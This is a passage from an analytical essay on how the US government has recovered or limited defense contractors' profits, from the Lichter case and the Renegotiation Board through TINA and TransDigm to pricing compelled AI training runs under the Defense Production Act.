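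The comparison with the draft is a persuasive argument that Congress had the power to act, but it does not show how much Congress had to pay. The government must pay owners just compensation for property it takes, even though it can draft soldiers without paying them a market wage.

Burton held that recovering excessive profits was less like taking property than like setting a maximum price or collecting an excess-profits tax, neither of which normally requires compensation. If renegotiation had counted as a taking, it would have been pointless, because the government would have owed the Lichters the same $27,019 it collected from them. The closest precedent was a 1924 decision that let the government recover part of the railroads' excess earnings.

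This was the most important step in the opinion, and Burton spent little time on it. The main objection is that taxes and price ceilings usually set a figure in advance, as the railroad law did with its 6% return on the value of a railroad's property. A contractor under renegotiation learned the figure only after doing the work. But this uncertainty is a stronger argument about delegation or fair procedure than about the taking of property, since few people would say that a tax becomes a taking because its rate is hard to predict.

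**Existing contracts.** The Lichters signed nine subcontracts in 1942, totaling $710,244, and officials wanted to recover about 10% of that. None of the contracts mentioned renegotiation, and four predated the Act. The Lichters said they had won all nine by competitive bidding.

Burton answered that a contract for war work was a war contract whether the parties signed it before or after April 28, 1942. Congress could let the government recover the profit if the contractor had not received the final payment by that date. The opinion gives little further reason for drawing the line at final payment. A practical defense is that a company may have already spent or distributed the profit once it has received its last payment, while a company still owed money has less reason to treat the matter as closed.

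The decision is compatible with *Bethlehem*, in which the Court held the government to its bargain. In that case the government had asked judges to change the price without a statute, and Black told it to go to Congress. It did, and Congress passed the statute at issue in *Lichter*. For a contractor, the two decisions together meant that a signed price was safe from the courts but not necessarily from later legislation.

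The firms argued that Congress had handed its own power to officials by letting them recover "excessive profits" without saying what those were. The definition of October 1942 was circular and did not clarify the term. The firms' argument was strongest for profits earned before the 1944 act listed factors for judging whether profits were excessive, as in the Lichter and Alexander cases.

Burton gave three reasons for upholding the law. First, he argued that war powers are of little use unless Congress can delegate them broadly. Second, Congress knew about the factors the War Department had published in August 1942 and did not object to them when it amended the law that October. Third, the phrase "excessive profits" was clear enough in context, and Congress did not have to supply "a specific formula" for a program that depended on flexibility. Burton also cited the limits Congress had imposed.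 The law was temporary, covered only war-related contracts, named senior officials to run it, and eventually gave companies a new hearing in the Tax Court.

The reliance on the War Department's factors is the weakest of these reasons. Officials cannot make up for a missing standard by writing their own, as the Supreme Court made much clearer in 2001 in *Whitman v. American Trucking*, a case about air pollution. But Congress chose to leave the factors alone in October 1942, which is at least some evidence that it approved of them. In *Whitman*, the Court also cited *Lichter* with approval for the point that Congress need not say how much profit is too much.

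None of the three firms had gone to the Tax Court within the 90 days allowed, apparently because they preferred to attack the whole law. Burton held that the Tax Court was their only route, so they had lost every argument they could have made there. The Lichters could no longer claim an exemption for construction work won by competitive bidding. The Pownalls could not argue that their contracts were too small, and Alexander could not argue that combing wool for private customers was not a war subcontract. Some of these arguments may have been good.

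The Pownalls had also complained that the order against them rested on undisclosed data and contained no findings. Burton answered that due process requires a hearing before an order becomes final, not at every earlier stage, and that the Tax Court would have provided one. This is reasonable if a company can afford a full trial. For Alexander, which owed less than $16,000 in cash for two years, a trial might have cost much of what it could hope to win.

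### The dissents and later criticism

No justice wrote an opinion arguing that the Act was unconstitutional. Justice William Douglas dissented in the Lichter case, but only on the Tax Court issue. The provision that made an unappealed order final applied to fiscal years ending after June 30, 1943, and the Lichters' profits came from 1942. Douglas concluded that going to the Tax Court was optional for earlier years, and that the Lichters deserved a hearing in the district court. His reading of the statute is quite convincing.

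Justice Robert Jackson voted for the government in the Pownall case but against it in the other two, without giving reasons. The Pownall order was the only one that officials had made under the 1944 rules, which listed factors for them to consider. Jackson may have thought the earlier law was too vague, or he may have agreed with Douglas about the Tax Court.

Burton conceded that the powers the Court was upholding were "capable of gross abuse" and that its ruling might leave some injustices without a remedy, though he suggested that Congress could provide relief after the war. He also cited *Hirabayashi v. United States*, the 1943 decision that upheld a curfew on Japanese Americans. That decision now has a very poor reputation, and a court threw out Gordon Hirabayashi's convictions in the 1980s. The citation is a good reason to distrust the opinion's most sweeping language about war powers,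 but a weaker reason to doubt the result, because returning part of a profit to the government that paid it is a much smaller imposition than a curfew based on ancestry.

Later courts have mostly cited *Lichter* on delegation. According to one legal database, the Supreme Court's passage about not needing a specific formula appears in 21 later decisions, including an environmental case.

### Peacetime and companies without government contracts

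The Court's holding was narrower than its language about total war might suggest. The case involved only subcontracts between private parties, and Burton noted that it did not cover contracts made directly with the government, or subcontracts on which the contractor had received final payment before the Act. The reasoning would probably extend to direct contracts, since the government's interest in the price is at least as strong there. Recovering money on a contract that both sides had finished would be harder to defend.

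The case for recovering profits in peacetime depends on whether the company agreed to it in advance. Congress's power to support an army and maintain a navy does not stop when a war ends, and the Vinson–Trammell cap had applied in peacetime for six years. A company that signs a contract with a profit limit or a renegotiation clause has accepted that term and could have turned the work down. But if Congress tried to reopen ordinary peacetime contracts that had no such clause, the government could not rely on the wartime emergency or on the law expiring soon after the war. The Court in *Lichter* did not decide whether the government would win without those arguments.

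The President has less freedom to act without Congress. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the seizure of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the seizure in *Youngstown Sheet and Tube v Sawyer* because neither the Constitution nor any statute authorized it. Congress had considered and rejected such a power in 1947. An official would presumably also need a statute, or a clause in the contract, to recover profits.

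A law like the Renegotiation Act can cover a company that has no contract with the government, as it did Alexander. But Burton emphasized in *Lichter* that the contracts were for war goods and that the government would ultimately pay for them. If a company sold only to private customers, and none of its products ended up in government orders, the decision would give little support for recovering its profits. The government could still tax those profits, or it could require the company to produce goods under a law like section 9 and pay it a fair price for them.

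Even the power to seize a company's property had uncertain limits when the company's main business was civilian. In April 1944 Roosevelt ordered the seizure of Montgomery Ward, a large retailer, after a labor dispute. According to Lawfare, a national security law site, the company's lawyers argued that its main business had nothing to do with the war. The 1943 law covered any plant, mine or facility equipped to make articles that might be required for the war effort or useful to it. A trial judge sided with the company and an appeals court with the government, but the government returned the property before the Supreme Court could rule.

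## Renegotiation after 1945 and the rules that replaced it

Congress let the wartime renegotiation law expire at the end of 1945. It revived the law for a limited set of contracts in 1948 and for most defense business in 1951, and reviews of companies' yearly profits continued into the 1970s. Since then, the government has relied mainly on examining a company's costs before agreeing to a price. This works only if officials see the costs and can refuse a price they think is too high.

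### The Renegotiation Board

The act of May 21, 1948, dealt with airplane contracts in particular, though exemptions kept its scope narrow. According to Smith, the Secretary of Defense set up a five-member board for each of the three services, and the three chairmen formed a review board above them.

After the Korean War began, the Secretary asked for a stronger law, and Congress passed the Renegotiation Act on March 23, 1951. It moved renegotiation from the military departments to a new agency, the Renegotiation Board, whose five members the President appointed with the Senate's consent. Like officials during the war, the Board looked at a company's total profit on defense business for the year and weighed much the same factors. A company that rejected the Board's finding could still get a new hearing in the Tax Court.

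In 1951 the Senate Finance Committee wanted to exempt companies with less than $500,000 of defense business a year from renegotiation. It argued that a limit of $100,000 would create about five times as much work and recover very little more money. Congress first set the limit at $250,000 and had raised it to $1 million by 1956.

The Board's staff fell from 742 in 1953 to 184 in 1968, although military purchasing during the Vietnam War was slightly above its Korean War level. In fiscal 1968 headquarters screened 4,354 company reports, cleared 81% of them, and sent 827 to its regional boards. The regional boards finished 567 cases that year and had 938 still waiting when it ended.

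The most disputed exemption covered standard commercial articles. If a company sold at least 35% of a product to customers other than the government, it could exclude its government sales of that product from the review. In Smith's example, a manufacturer that sells 650,000 bolts to the government and 350,000 to other buyers could exclude all 650,000. The reasoning was that private customers would not accept an excessive price, but this is less convincing if no other company makes the bolt. Congress raised the required share to 55% in 1968.

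By 1977 the Board had recovered about $1.1 billion, compared with $11 billion (before tax credits) under the wartime law. Some of its largest cases involved aircraft companies. McDonnell Aircraft agreed in a 1955 settlement to return $1.45 million of the $10.1 million it had made on $91.6 million of sales in fiscal 1951, according to *McDonnell Aircraft Corp. v. United States*. That cut its margin from 11% to 9.4% of sales. The Board ordered North American Aviation to return $20 million for 1953 and 1954, and the company went to court.

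### Boeing's profits for 1952

In *Boeing Co. v. Renegotiation Board* (1962), the U.S. Tax Court decided how much Boeing should have earned in 1952, mostly for building the B-47 jet bomber and the KC-97 tanker. Boeing had made $56.7 million on its defense work, and the Board ordered it to return $9.8 million. After Boeing appealed, the Board raised its claim to $20 million, and the court set the amount at $13 million. The appeal cost Boeing another $3.2 million before tax, and the ruling came almost ten years after Boeing had earned the money.

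The government had provided most of what Boeing needed for the work. At the Wichita plant, where Boeing built its B-47s, the government owned an average of $34.9 million of plant and equipment in 1952, and Boeing owned $2.4 million. Boeing paid no rent for its military work there. The government also paid for the special tooling, on which Boeing earned a profit, and reimbursed most costs as the work went on.

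Boeing wanted the court to judge its profit as a share of sales. The court refused because that measure doesn't reflect who provided the factory. It agreed with the Board that Boeing had acted partly as a manager of government property, and noted that Boeing's profit rates were about the same as those for work done entirely in a company's own plant.

The Board preferred to compare the profit with Boeing's net worth, which gave a much more striking figure. But the court thought the company's books left out its most valuable asset, the skill of its engineers and managers. It decided that this was worth at least as much as everything on the books, which roughly halved Boeing's rate of return:

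| | Profit as share of net worth, 1952 |
|---|---|
| Boeing, book net worth at start of year | 98% |
| Boeing, average net worth plus know-how | about 50% |
| Six aircraft manufacturers without long-term debt, before renegotiation | about 44% |
| All manufacturers | 22.1% |

Nobody had given the court a specific value for Boeing's know-how. The court was right that a design team can be worth more than a company's machines, but it could have reached almost any rate of return by choosing a different value for the know-how. The opinion also contains no calculation that leads to $13 million. After returning that amount, Boeing still had a profit of about 39% of the adjusted net worth.

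The Board argued that Boeing had been inefficient. The court found some fault with the company, which had delivered only 22 of 36 B-50 bombers and had designed KC-97 fuel tanks that collapsed in use. But it considered the B-47 work reasonably efficient, partly because costs had followed a 65% learning curve when the industry average was 80%. After four doublings of output, an aircraft costs 18% as much as the first one on a 65% curve and 41% as much on an 80% curve.

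The Board replied that the early aircraft carried large one-time costs, which made the later improvement look steeper. This objection was stronger than the court acknowledged, because a company that spends too much on its first few aircraft will also have a steep curve.

Boeing earned most of its B-47 profit under an incentive contract, which paid 8% of the target cost plus 20% of any saving below the target. The two sides did not agree on the firm target until November 1952, months after Boeing had finished the hundredth aircraft. Each extra dollar in the target would earn Boeing 8 cents in basic profit and another 20 cents for a "saving" it had not made. The court called the use of these rates "an unconscionable exploitation of the United States", even though it had found that skilled negotiators on both sides bargained in good faith and set the target more than $30 million below Boeing's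 proposal.

The court was right about the danger of high estimates, but paying the 8% on actual cost, as it preferred, would have weakened the incentive to save. Once the target was fixed, Boeing kept 20 cents of every dollar it saved. Under the court's method it would have kept only 12 cents, because its basic profit would have fallen along with its costs.

The case also shows how renegotiation treated research that a company paid for itself. In 1952 Boeing spent $1.7 million on a jet prototype without a contract. The prototype led to the 707 airliner and the KC-135 tanker, and the court found that Boeing's decision gave the Air Force a jet tanker two years sooner. But the court would not let Boeing deduct the money from its 1952 defense profits, because the prototype was a lasting asset that the company owned. Bell had done better with its experimental costs in the dispute described earlier,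 where the contract's cost rules covered them. Boeing could have avoided the problem by waiting for a government contract, but the Air Force would then have received its tanker later.

### The return of the 1934 cap

Congress kept extending the 1951 act for a few years at a time, until it let the coverage lapse on September 30, 1976. The Board continued to work through a backlog of about 1,900 cases. President Carter had wanted a stronger board, but Congress cut off its funding from the end of March 1979. *An Economic Perspective on the Law of Excessive Profits Recovery*, a 1978 law review comment, attributes this mainly to frustration with the Board's rising costs and slow work, and finds little sign that Congress had closely examined whether profit reviews made sense in peacetime.

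Congress had suspended the Vinson–Trammell profit limits only while the Renegotiation Act was in effect. When renegotiation ended, the limits of 10% for naval vessels and 12% for aircraft applied again. The Treasury's regulations for them dated from 1937.

The cap still had its original threshold of $10,000, low enough by then to cover very small orders. In *Suspension of the Vinson-Trammell Act* (1980), GAO warned that the law now reached practically every level of supplier to a military ship or aircraft, including small businesses that had never been subject to a profit limit and companies whose ordinary commercial products ended up in an airplane. GAO supported a bill to suspend the cap until October 1981 while Congress decided what to do.

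GAO did not want to abolish profit limits altogether. In *Profit Limitation Legislation* (1981), GAO asked for at least a standby law that would take effect in a national emergency, and it thought some limit was also desirable whenever defense spending grew quickly. If Congress preferred to repair the 1934 law, GAO suggested these changes:

- cover all defense goods, but only completed contracts negotiated without competition and the first level of subcontracts under them;
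- raise the threshold to at least $5 million;
- measure profit as a return on investment instead of a percentage of price or cost;
- use current defense cost rules, and say clearly when losses can offset profits;
- simplify the reports, audit a sample of them, and impose stiff penalties on companies that do not file.

The change to return on investment mattered most, because the old cap ignored how much of its own capital a company had put in. But officials would then have had to decide what counted as investment, a problem the Tax Court had faced with Boeing.

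In December 1981 Congress chose something close to GAO's minimum, replacing the cap with a presidential power to issue profit controls after a declaration of war or national emergency. It later repealed that power too, and no general limit on defense profits has replaced it.

### Checking costs before agreeing on a price

The main safeguard today is the Truth in Negotiations Act (TINA) of 1962. It applies to large contracts where officials cannot rely on competition or a commercial market to show that a price is fair. The company must give officials its "cost or pricing data" and certify that they are current, accurate and complete. In Federal News Network's *A sweeping NDAA change could strip away decades of cost rules* (2025), the procurement lawyer Dan Ramish explains that the term covers every fact a prudent buyer or seller would expect to affect the negotiation, from suppliers' quotes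 to management decisions that could change costs.

Suppose a company tells officials that an order will cost $1 million, and they agree on a price of $1.1 million. If the company had a supplier's quote that would have lowered the cost by $100,000, the government can recover the overcharge with interest. If the company knowingly hid the quote, it could also face a fraud case. If the company instead discloses everything but asks for $2 million, and no one else makes the part, officials can argue, wait, or look for another supplier. But if they sign, the Truth in Negotiations Act (TINA) gives them no claim to the $1 million of profit.

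Two other sets of rules support the negotiation. Cost accounting standards govern how larger contractors measure their costs and divide them among contracts, the question that had kept Bell in dispute for years. Profit guidelines help Defense Department negotiators set a target by assigning percentages to factors such as technical risk, contract type and the company's investment in facilities. These factors resemble the wartime ones, but the target is only a bargaining position, and the company can refuse it.

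GAO told Congress in 1981 that the Truth in Negotiations Act and the accounting standards improved on what had existed in 1934, but could not control profits when a supplier without competitors wanted to exploit its position. GAO had little evidence that such profits were common. Its last study, from 1971, had found significantly lower profits on defense work than on comparable commercial work.

### TransDigm's spare parts

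TransDigm, a maker of aircraft components, is the best-known recent example of the problem GAO described. *Presidential Power over Defense Contracts* (Ring, 2024) describes its strategy as buying companies that are the only source of a part and then raising the price. The Defense Department's inspector general examined 106 TransDigm products and found profits above 15%, which it counted as excess, on 105 of them. TransDigm made one part for $125 and sold it to the government for more than $1,600. Another part cost $189 and sold for $7,495, almost 40 times as much.

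In 2022, a House committee demanded that TransDigm refund about $21 million. The company had refunded $16 million after a similar hearing in 2019, but this time it refused. It had broken no law, and its chief executive told the committee that a profit limit "does not exist in law or policy."

Most of these sales did not come under the Truth in Negotiations Act (TINA). Between January 2017 and June 2019, the Defense Department gave TransDigm 5,023 contracts that were too small to require certified cost data. They were worth about $270 million in total, an average of roughly $54,000 each. A company can also avoid the requirement if its product counts as commercial. Since the 1990s, that status has not depended on the product's price or on whether the public can buy it.

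Yearly renegotiation would have dealt with the first problem, because it added up all of a company's defense sales. TransDigm's contracts came to about $570 million in two and a half years, far above the old Board's $1 million limit. TransDigm might still have claimed the exemption for standard commercial articles, but only with substantial sales of the same part to other customers.

Ring estimates that the Defense Department could be overpaying by at least $15 billion a year if TransDigm's pricing is typical. Ring divides the $20.8 million of excess profit found in the sample by the total value of TransDigm's contracts, then applies the resulting 3.7% to everything the department spends on contractors. This probably understates the excess at TransDigm, since the auditors reviewed only some of its products. But TransDigm's pricing is unlikely to be typical, because the company specializes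 in parts with a single supplier, so the estimate is weak evidence about contractors in general.

### Could officials already lower a signed price?

Ring argues that the government did not need TransDigm's consent. Public Law 85-804, passed in 1958, lets the President authorize departments to amend contracts "without regard to other provisions of law" if this would help the national defense. Officials have used it to pay contractors more, to pay them in advance, and to protect them against unusual liabilities. Ring points out that the text does not require an amendment to favor the contractor. Ring proposes using the law to reduce prices in extreme cases, with new procedures to protect the companies.

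Ring also draws on a long history of officials cutting contract prices after signing, often without a statute. In 1862, a War Department commission reviewed more than a hundred contracts for rifles and other arms. Within about three months it saved $17 million, about 35% of the value it reviewed. The Supreme Court later largely upheld this kind of revision.

The history since 1941 gives much less support to the argument that the 1958 law lets the President reduce any defense price. That law grew out of a similar provision in the First War Powers Act of December 1941, and Ring acknowledges that officials used that provision only for upward revisions. They made downward revisions under the renegotiation laws. If the President could already reduce any defense price, Congress would have had little reason to create renegotiation in April 1942, revive it in 1948 and 1951, or argue about the Vinson–Trammell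 cap in 1981.

The law lets departments "enter into" contract amendments, which normally requires both sides to agree. A judge might also apply the major questions doctrine, under which the Supreme Court expects Congress to clearly authorize officials to use a power of great economic importance. A general permission to amend contracts is probably not clear enough to cover taking back profits across an industry that receives more than $400 billion a year.

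A contractor could also argue that its signed price is property and that the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for taking it. The government would cite *Lichter*, but in that case the Supreme Court relied on a temporary wartime law that Congress had written for the purpose. Ring considers and rejects objections based on past practice, delegation, the major questions doctrine and the Fifth Amendment. The argument from past practice still seems very hard to overcome. A court would be much more likely to accept a price reduction if the contract allowed it.

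### The changes of 2025 and 2026

Congress has recently moved toward asking for less cost data. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law on December 18, 2025, raised the TINA threshold from $2.5 million to $10 million for contracts signed after June 30, 2026. According to Inside Government Contracts' *The $10 Million TINA Threshold Is Now in Effect* (2026), older contracts keep the lower threshold, usually even when the two sides modify them, so both thresholds will be in use for years. Officials must still decide whether a price below $10 million is reasonable, and they can ask for cost information without the certificate.

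The higher threshold would not have affected TransDigm's small orders, which were already exempt. But on contracts between $2.5 million and $10 million with a single supplier, officials will no longer receive certified figures and will have to ask for less reliable information.

Section 1826 of the same act goes further by exempting "nontraditional" defense contractors from three sets of rules on defense contracts: the requirement for certified cost data, the detailed principles for deciding which costs are allowable, and the standards for a contractor's accounting and other business systems. A company qualifies if, in the past year, it has not performed a defense contract subject to full coverage under the cost accounting standards. All small businesses qualify, and Ramish cites an estimate by George Mason University's Baroni Center that only 7.5% of the defense industrial base could not.

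The 7.5% presumably counts companies, and the large established contractors among them receive a much bigger share of the money. But Congress is raising the thresholds for the accounting standards to $35 million for an individual contract and $100 million for full coverage, so more companies will be able to qualify over time. Officials can withdraw an exemption if they notify Congress, but Ramish expects withdrawals to be rare.

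There is a good case for these exemptions. The cost principles alone run to about 75 pages, and a company that sells mainly to private customers may decide that government work is not worth the trouble. If several companies are competing for the order, officials may not need to know each company's costs. But the exemption applies even without competition, so a nontraditional contractor that is the only source of something the military needs can refuse to certify its costs. Officials will then have trouble telling whether it is efficient or expensive.

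The White House has meanwhile tried to influence what contractors do with their profits. In an executive order of January 7, 2026, President Trump told the Secretary of Defense to identify contractors that were performing badly, producing too slowly, investing too little of their own money in capacity, or giving too little priority to government orders. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Issues Executive Order Prioritizing the Warfighter in Defense Contracting* (2026) explains that the order seeks to stop these companies from buying back shares or paying dividends until they fix the problem. The order also gave the Secretary 60 days to ensure that new contracts would contain such a ban. The law firm Reed Smith noted that the order did not define its key terms or specify how officials should measure underperformance.

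Under this order, a company that makes $10 million in excess profit keeps it, and the government pays the same price. The order could achieve its main purpose of more factories and faster deliveries, but it would not affect a supplier that charged 40 times its cost and delivered on time.

Senators Mike Lee and Elizabeth Warren say the order is already working. Their staff found that four large contractors (General Dynamics, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and RTX) together paid shareholders 36% less in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to KSL's *Lee, Warren find common ground on limiting stock buybacks for defense companies*. Many had also increased their capital spending. The timing fits the senators' claim, but the figures cover a single quarter, and the senators were promoting a bill to write the order into law. Companies with more purchase orders might have kept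 more cash to expand anyway.

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee added similar restrictions to its defense bill for fiscal 2027. Jamison (2026), in *Senate Panel Advances NDAA Measure Restricting Defense Contractor Stock Buybacks*, reports that contractors would have to submit plans to expand capacity, and that those paying shareholders would need a waiver from the Secretary to receive contracts. The Aerospace Industries Association objected that this would discourage investment and keep new companies out of the defense market. Investors do have less reason to put money into a company that may not be allowed to pay any of it back, so the restrictions could make it harder to raise capital for the factories the government wants.

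## Paying AI companies for government-directed work

As of late 2026, the government's main tool for making a company do defense work is the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 for the Korean War. The President can use it to make a company accept a government order and fill it before its other work. Section 9 of the 1940 draft law gave the President much the same power, but it also let the Secretary of War or the Navy decide what price was reasonable. The 1950 act has no such provision. In February 2026 Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth threatened to use the act against Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude, so the act's price terms now matter to AI developers as well as to makers of aircraft parts.

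### What the Defense Production Act says about price

In section 707, the U.S. Congress prohibited discrimination against priority orders "by charging higher prices or by imposing different terms and conditions". The Code of Federal Regulations' *Acceptance and rejection of rated orders* (2019) bases the comparison on "comparable unrated orders", meaning similar orders without a government priority rating. With some exceptions, a company must accept every rated order it receives.

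The rule stops a company from charging the government more than it charges other customers for the same work, but it does not refer to the company's costs or profit. Suppose an AI company charges businesses $100 for a certain amount of use of its model. It can't charge the government $120 for the same use under a priority order, but it can charge $100 even if the work costs it only $20.

It also needs a comparable order. One is easy to find if the government wants access to a model the company already sells, but much harder to find if the government orders a new training run, the long computation that produces a model, using classified data and to its own specifications. If the company has never sold such a thing, the two sides have to work out a price from the expected cost, as the government and aircraft makers did for a new bomber in 1940.

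The government can also issue allocation orders, which direct how a company uses its materials, services or facilities. For example, an official might reserve part of a data center for government work. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Mandatory acceptance of an allocation order* again prohibits the company from charging higher prices or imposing terms that differ from those it used before the order. This rule works fairly well for computing capacity, which companies already rent to one another at market prices.

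The original act gave the government more control over prices. It included powers to requisition property and to cap prices and wages, but Congress let those powers expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog group. An official who thinks a company's ordinary price is too high now has to bargain, buy from someone else, or rely on another law.

### Whether the act is in force

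Most of the act's powers are temporary, and Congress has let them lapse twice in the last 40 years, most recently in October and November 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026), the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 then moved the expiry date from January 30 to September 30, 2026. Congress moved it again, to December 11, 2026, in the stopgap spending law for fiscal 2027. The temporary powers were therefore still in force in early December, but would expire within days unless Congress extended them again.

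The price rule in section 707 is permanent, but it has little effect on new work if nobody can issue a new priority order. According to the law firm Haynes Boone, agencies could not issue new rated contracts or add a rating to existing ones during the 2025 lapse, but they could arguably still place rated orders under umbrella contracts that already had a rating. An AI company with such a contract might have to accept a priority order even during a lapse.

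The House Financial Services Committee voted 41–0 in April 2026 for a bill that would extend the Defense Production Act to September 2031. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the President can currently use the priority power whenever he considers it necessary or appropriate for national defense. This is subject to findings that the material is scarce and critical and that the government could not otherwise get it without seriously disrupting the civilian market. The bill would also require a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. None of the main changes in the report's summary concerns the price of a compulsory order.

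The scarcity finding applies better to computers than to models. A company that has trained a model can give the government a copy without taking it away from anyone else, so the model itself does not seem scarce, though the chips needed to run it may well be.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Defense Department and Anthropic had been negotiating for months over how the military could use the company's AI, according to Fortune (2026). On February 24, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until 5:01 p.m. that Friday to agree to the department's terms. Hegseth wanted Anthropic to allow all "lawful" uses, but the company refused to allow two uses, autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

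Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) first reported that Hegseth had threatened Anthropic with one of two penalties. The department would either cut ties and label the company a "supply chain risk", which would make military contractors stop dealing with it, or invoke the Defense Production Act to force the company to adapt its model to military needs. A senior Pentagon official told reporters that the act would let the military use Anthropic's tools "if they want to or not", according to Michigan Public (2026).

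These threats are hard to reconcile, since one implies that the company is too dangerous to buy from and the other that it is too important to do without. Aircraft manufacturers in 1940 received a more consistent message, because nobody in the War Department proposed to stop buying from Boeing.

Whether the act could have forced Anthropic to comply is uncertain. Writing in Lawfare, Alan Rozenshtein argued that the answer depended on what exactly the government was demanding, and that the statute's ambiguities helped both sides. The same distinction matters for price:

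- **An existing model on the usual terms.** This looks like an ordinary priority order, and the company's commercial price applies.
- **An existing model without the usual restrictions.** The act prohibits worse terms for the government than for comparable customers. If every customer accepts the same restrictions, that rule gives the government little help in removing them, and there may be no commercial price for the unrestricted version.
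- **A newly trained model.** Here the legal objection is stronger, because the company would have to make something it does not sell, and there is no market price at all.

Bloomberg Government's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026) predicted a "massive legal fight" if the department carried out its threats, and put Anthropic's value at $380 billion. International Business Times UK's *Why Pete Hegseth Is Demanding Anthropic Remove Its AI Safety Limits* put the company's Pentagon contract at $200 million. If both figures are right, the whole contract equaled about 0.05% of the company's value. Losing it would have hurt Anthropic far less than losing the P-39 would have hurt Bell. The supply chain label was a more serious threat because it could also drive away private customers.

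Rozenshtein also thought that lawmakers should decide how the military may use AI, instead of leaving the question to the Defense Department and a private company. The same reasoning applies to what the government pays AI companies. The Supreme Court took a similar view of shipbuilding profits in 1942, when it said that limiting them was a matter for Congress.

A contract for access to an existing model is fairly easy to price, but a large training run would be harder, partly because officials might know little about its cost. Under the 2025 changes to cost-data law, an AI company normally doesn't have to certify its costs to the Defense Department if it has no recent defense contract under full cost accounting standards. Officials could still ask for an estimate, but they would have trouble checking it.

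### One training run under three methods

In a hypothetical case, the government directs an AI company to carry out a training run that both sides estimate will cost $2.5 billion, but it ends up costing $1.5 billion. Under a fixed-fee contract, the fee is 6% of the estimate, or $150 million. Under a fixed-price contract, the price is the estimate plus the same $150 million, or $2.65 billion.

The last column shows what would have happened if the estimate had been wrong by the same amount in the other direction. All profits are before tax, in millions of dollars.

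| Method | Profit if cost is $1.5 billion | Government pays | Profit if cost is $3.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed price with no limit | 1,150 | 2,650 | −850 |
| Fixed price, profit capped at 10% of price | 265 | 1,765 | −850 |
| Cost plus fixed fee | 150 | 1,650 | 150 |
| Fixed price, strict review | 182 | 1,682 | −850 |
| Fixed price, review that rewards efficiency | 350 | 1,850 | −850 |

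Under the cap, the company keeps $265 million and returns $885 million. The first $115 million it saves raises its profit to the limit, and it keeps nothing from any further savings.

The cap allows more profit than the fixed fee, but the company still bears the whole of any loss. If costs of $1.5 billion and $3.5 billion are equally likely, it would lose about $293 million on average. To average the $150 million profit that both sides intended, it would have to ask for about $3.45 billion, or 38% more than the estimated cost. Aircraft companies faced a less extreme version of this problem in the summer of 1940.

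Under the fixed fee, the company earns $150 million in either case and the government gets the whole saving. This is the cheapest result in the table for the government, assuming the company would have cut its costs just as far without any reward, which the record of fixed-fee contracts gives reason to doubt.

A company also gains the least from a dishonest estimate under a fixed fee. If the company knew all along that the run would cost $1.5 billion, the inflated estimate raised its fee by $60 million, from $90 million to $150 million. Under a fixed price with no profit limit, it would have earned an extra $1.06 billion.

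The result of the review depends on the reviewers, so the table shows two possibilities. In the strict review, they allow the company a profit of 10.8% of the final price, which is one estimate of companies' average margin after wartime renegotiation.

In the other review, the reviewers ask why the run cost less. Suppose $600 million of the saving came from a fall in the price of rented computing, and $400 million from a better training method the company invented. The reviewers let the company keep its expected $150 million plus half of the $400 million, for a total of $350 million. This follows the wartime factors more closely and gives the company a reason to look for better methods.

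But the wartime boards had far better evidence for such a judgment. They could compare three makers of the same part, or the first hundred aircraft with the next hundred. A large training run happens once, and the next one will probably use different chips, data and methods. Competitors also keep their costs secret. The reviewers might have little except the company's own account of how it saved the money.

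The company also bears any losses itself under a review. If this run was its only large government job, it would have no other profits under review to offset them.

Lower taxes would make the review more valuable to the government than it was during the war. At the wartime tax ceiling of 80%, a recovery of $800 million would leave the government only $160 million better off after the tax credit. At today's federal corporate rate of 21%, it would gain $632 million. The company's after-tax loss would grow by the same amount, giving it more reason to fight the recovery.

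### Who pays for the computers

Unlike the wartime aircraft makers, AI companies and their cloud suppliers have built their data centers largely with private money, so a company directed to do government work may be using billions of dollars' worth of its own equipment.

Suppose the training run uses $3 billion of computers and buildings for four months. Under the British wartime method, a basic return of 7.5% a year on that capital would be $75 million, and a return of 15% a year would be $150 million. If the run took a full year, even the basic return would be $225 million, more than the fixed fee. A second company that rented all its computers would earn the same fixed fee with almost no capital of its own, and the rent it charged to the contract would already include a return for the computers' owner.

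The British method deals with this difference best because its allowance rises with the capital a company provides and how long that capital is in use. The American boards had no set rate for this, and profit caps and fixed fees do not vary with capital.

All these methods depend on how quickly the equipment loses its value. If the $3 billion of equipment lasts three years, four months of use costs about $333 million. If it lasts six years, the cost is $167 million. The difference is larger than the fixed fee, and the company can predict better than the auditors when it will replace its chips. A contract could set the chips' assumed life in advance, much as Congress did for war factories with the five-year write-off.

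The government could instead pay for the data center and let the company run it, which was the usual solution for aircraft. Title III of the Defense Production Act allows loans, purchases and subsidies to expand production. But purchases and subsidies worth more than $50 million for one industrial shortfall currently require an act of Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service. The House bill would remove that requirement.

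Even then, the money has to be available. GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the stopgap funding law bars the Defense Department from starting projects that had no funding in fiscal 2026. A new government data center or training run would presumably have to wait for a full-year budget.

### Shares as pay

AI companies pay many of their staff partly in shares, which wartime auditors rarely had to value because they worked from payrolls and paid invoices. Suppose a company grants an engineer shares worth $400,000, and they are worth $1.2 million by the time the engineer can sell them. The company has paid out no cash, but the grant is a real cost to its existing owners, who now hold a smaller part of the company. An auditor could put that cost at $400,000 or $1.2 million, depending on which date they used.

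Using the later value would make the government pay three times as much for the same work because investors had become more optimistic, perhaps partly due to the government contract. The value on the grant date is a better basis for reimbursement, and the two sides can estimate it before the work begins.

Share pay also makes a profit limit easy to avoid. In the training-run example, the company owes the government $885 million under the 10% cap. If it gives its staff another $100 million of shares and counts them as a cost, it owes only $785 million. The staff gain $100 million, the owners lose nothing overall, and the government pays for it. Jack and Heintz did something similar with cash bonuses.

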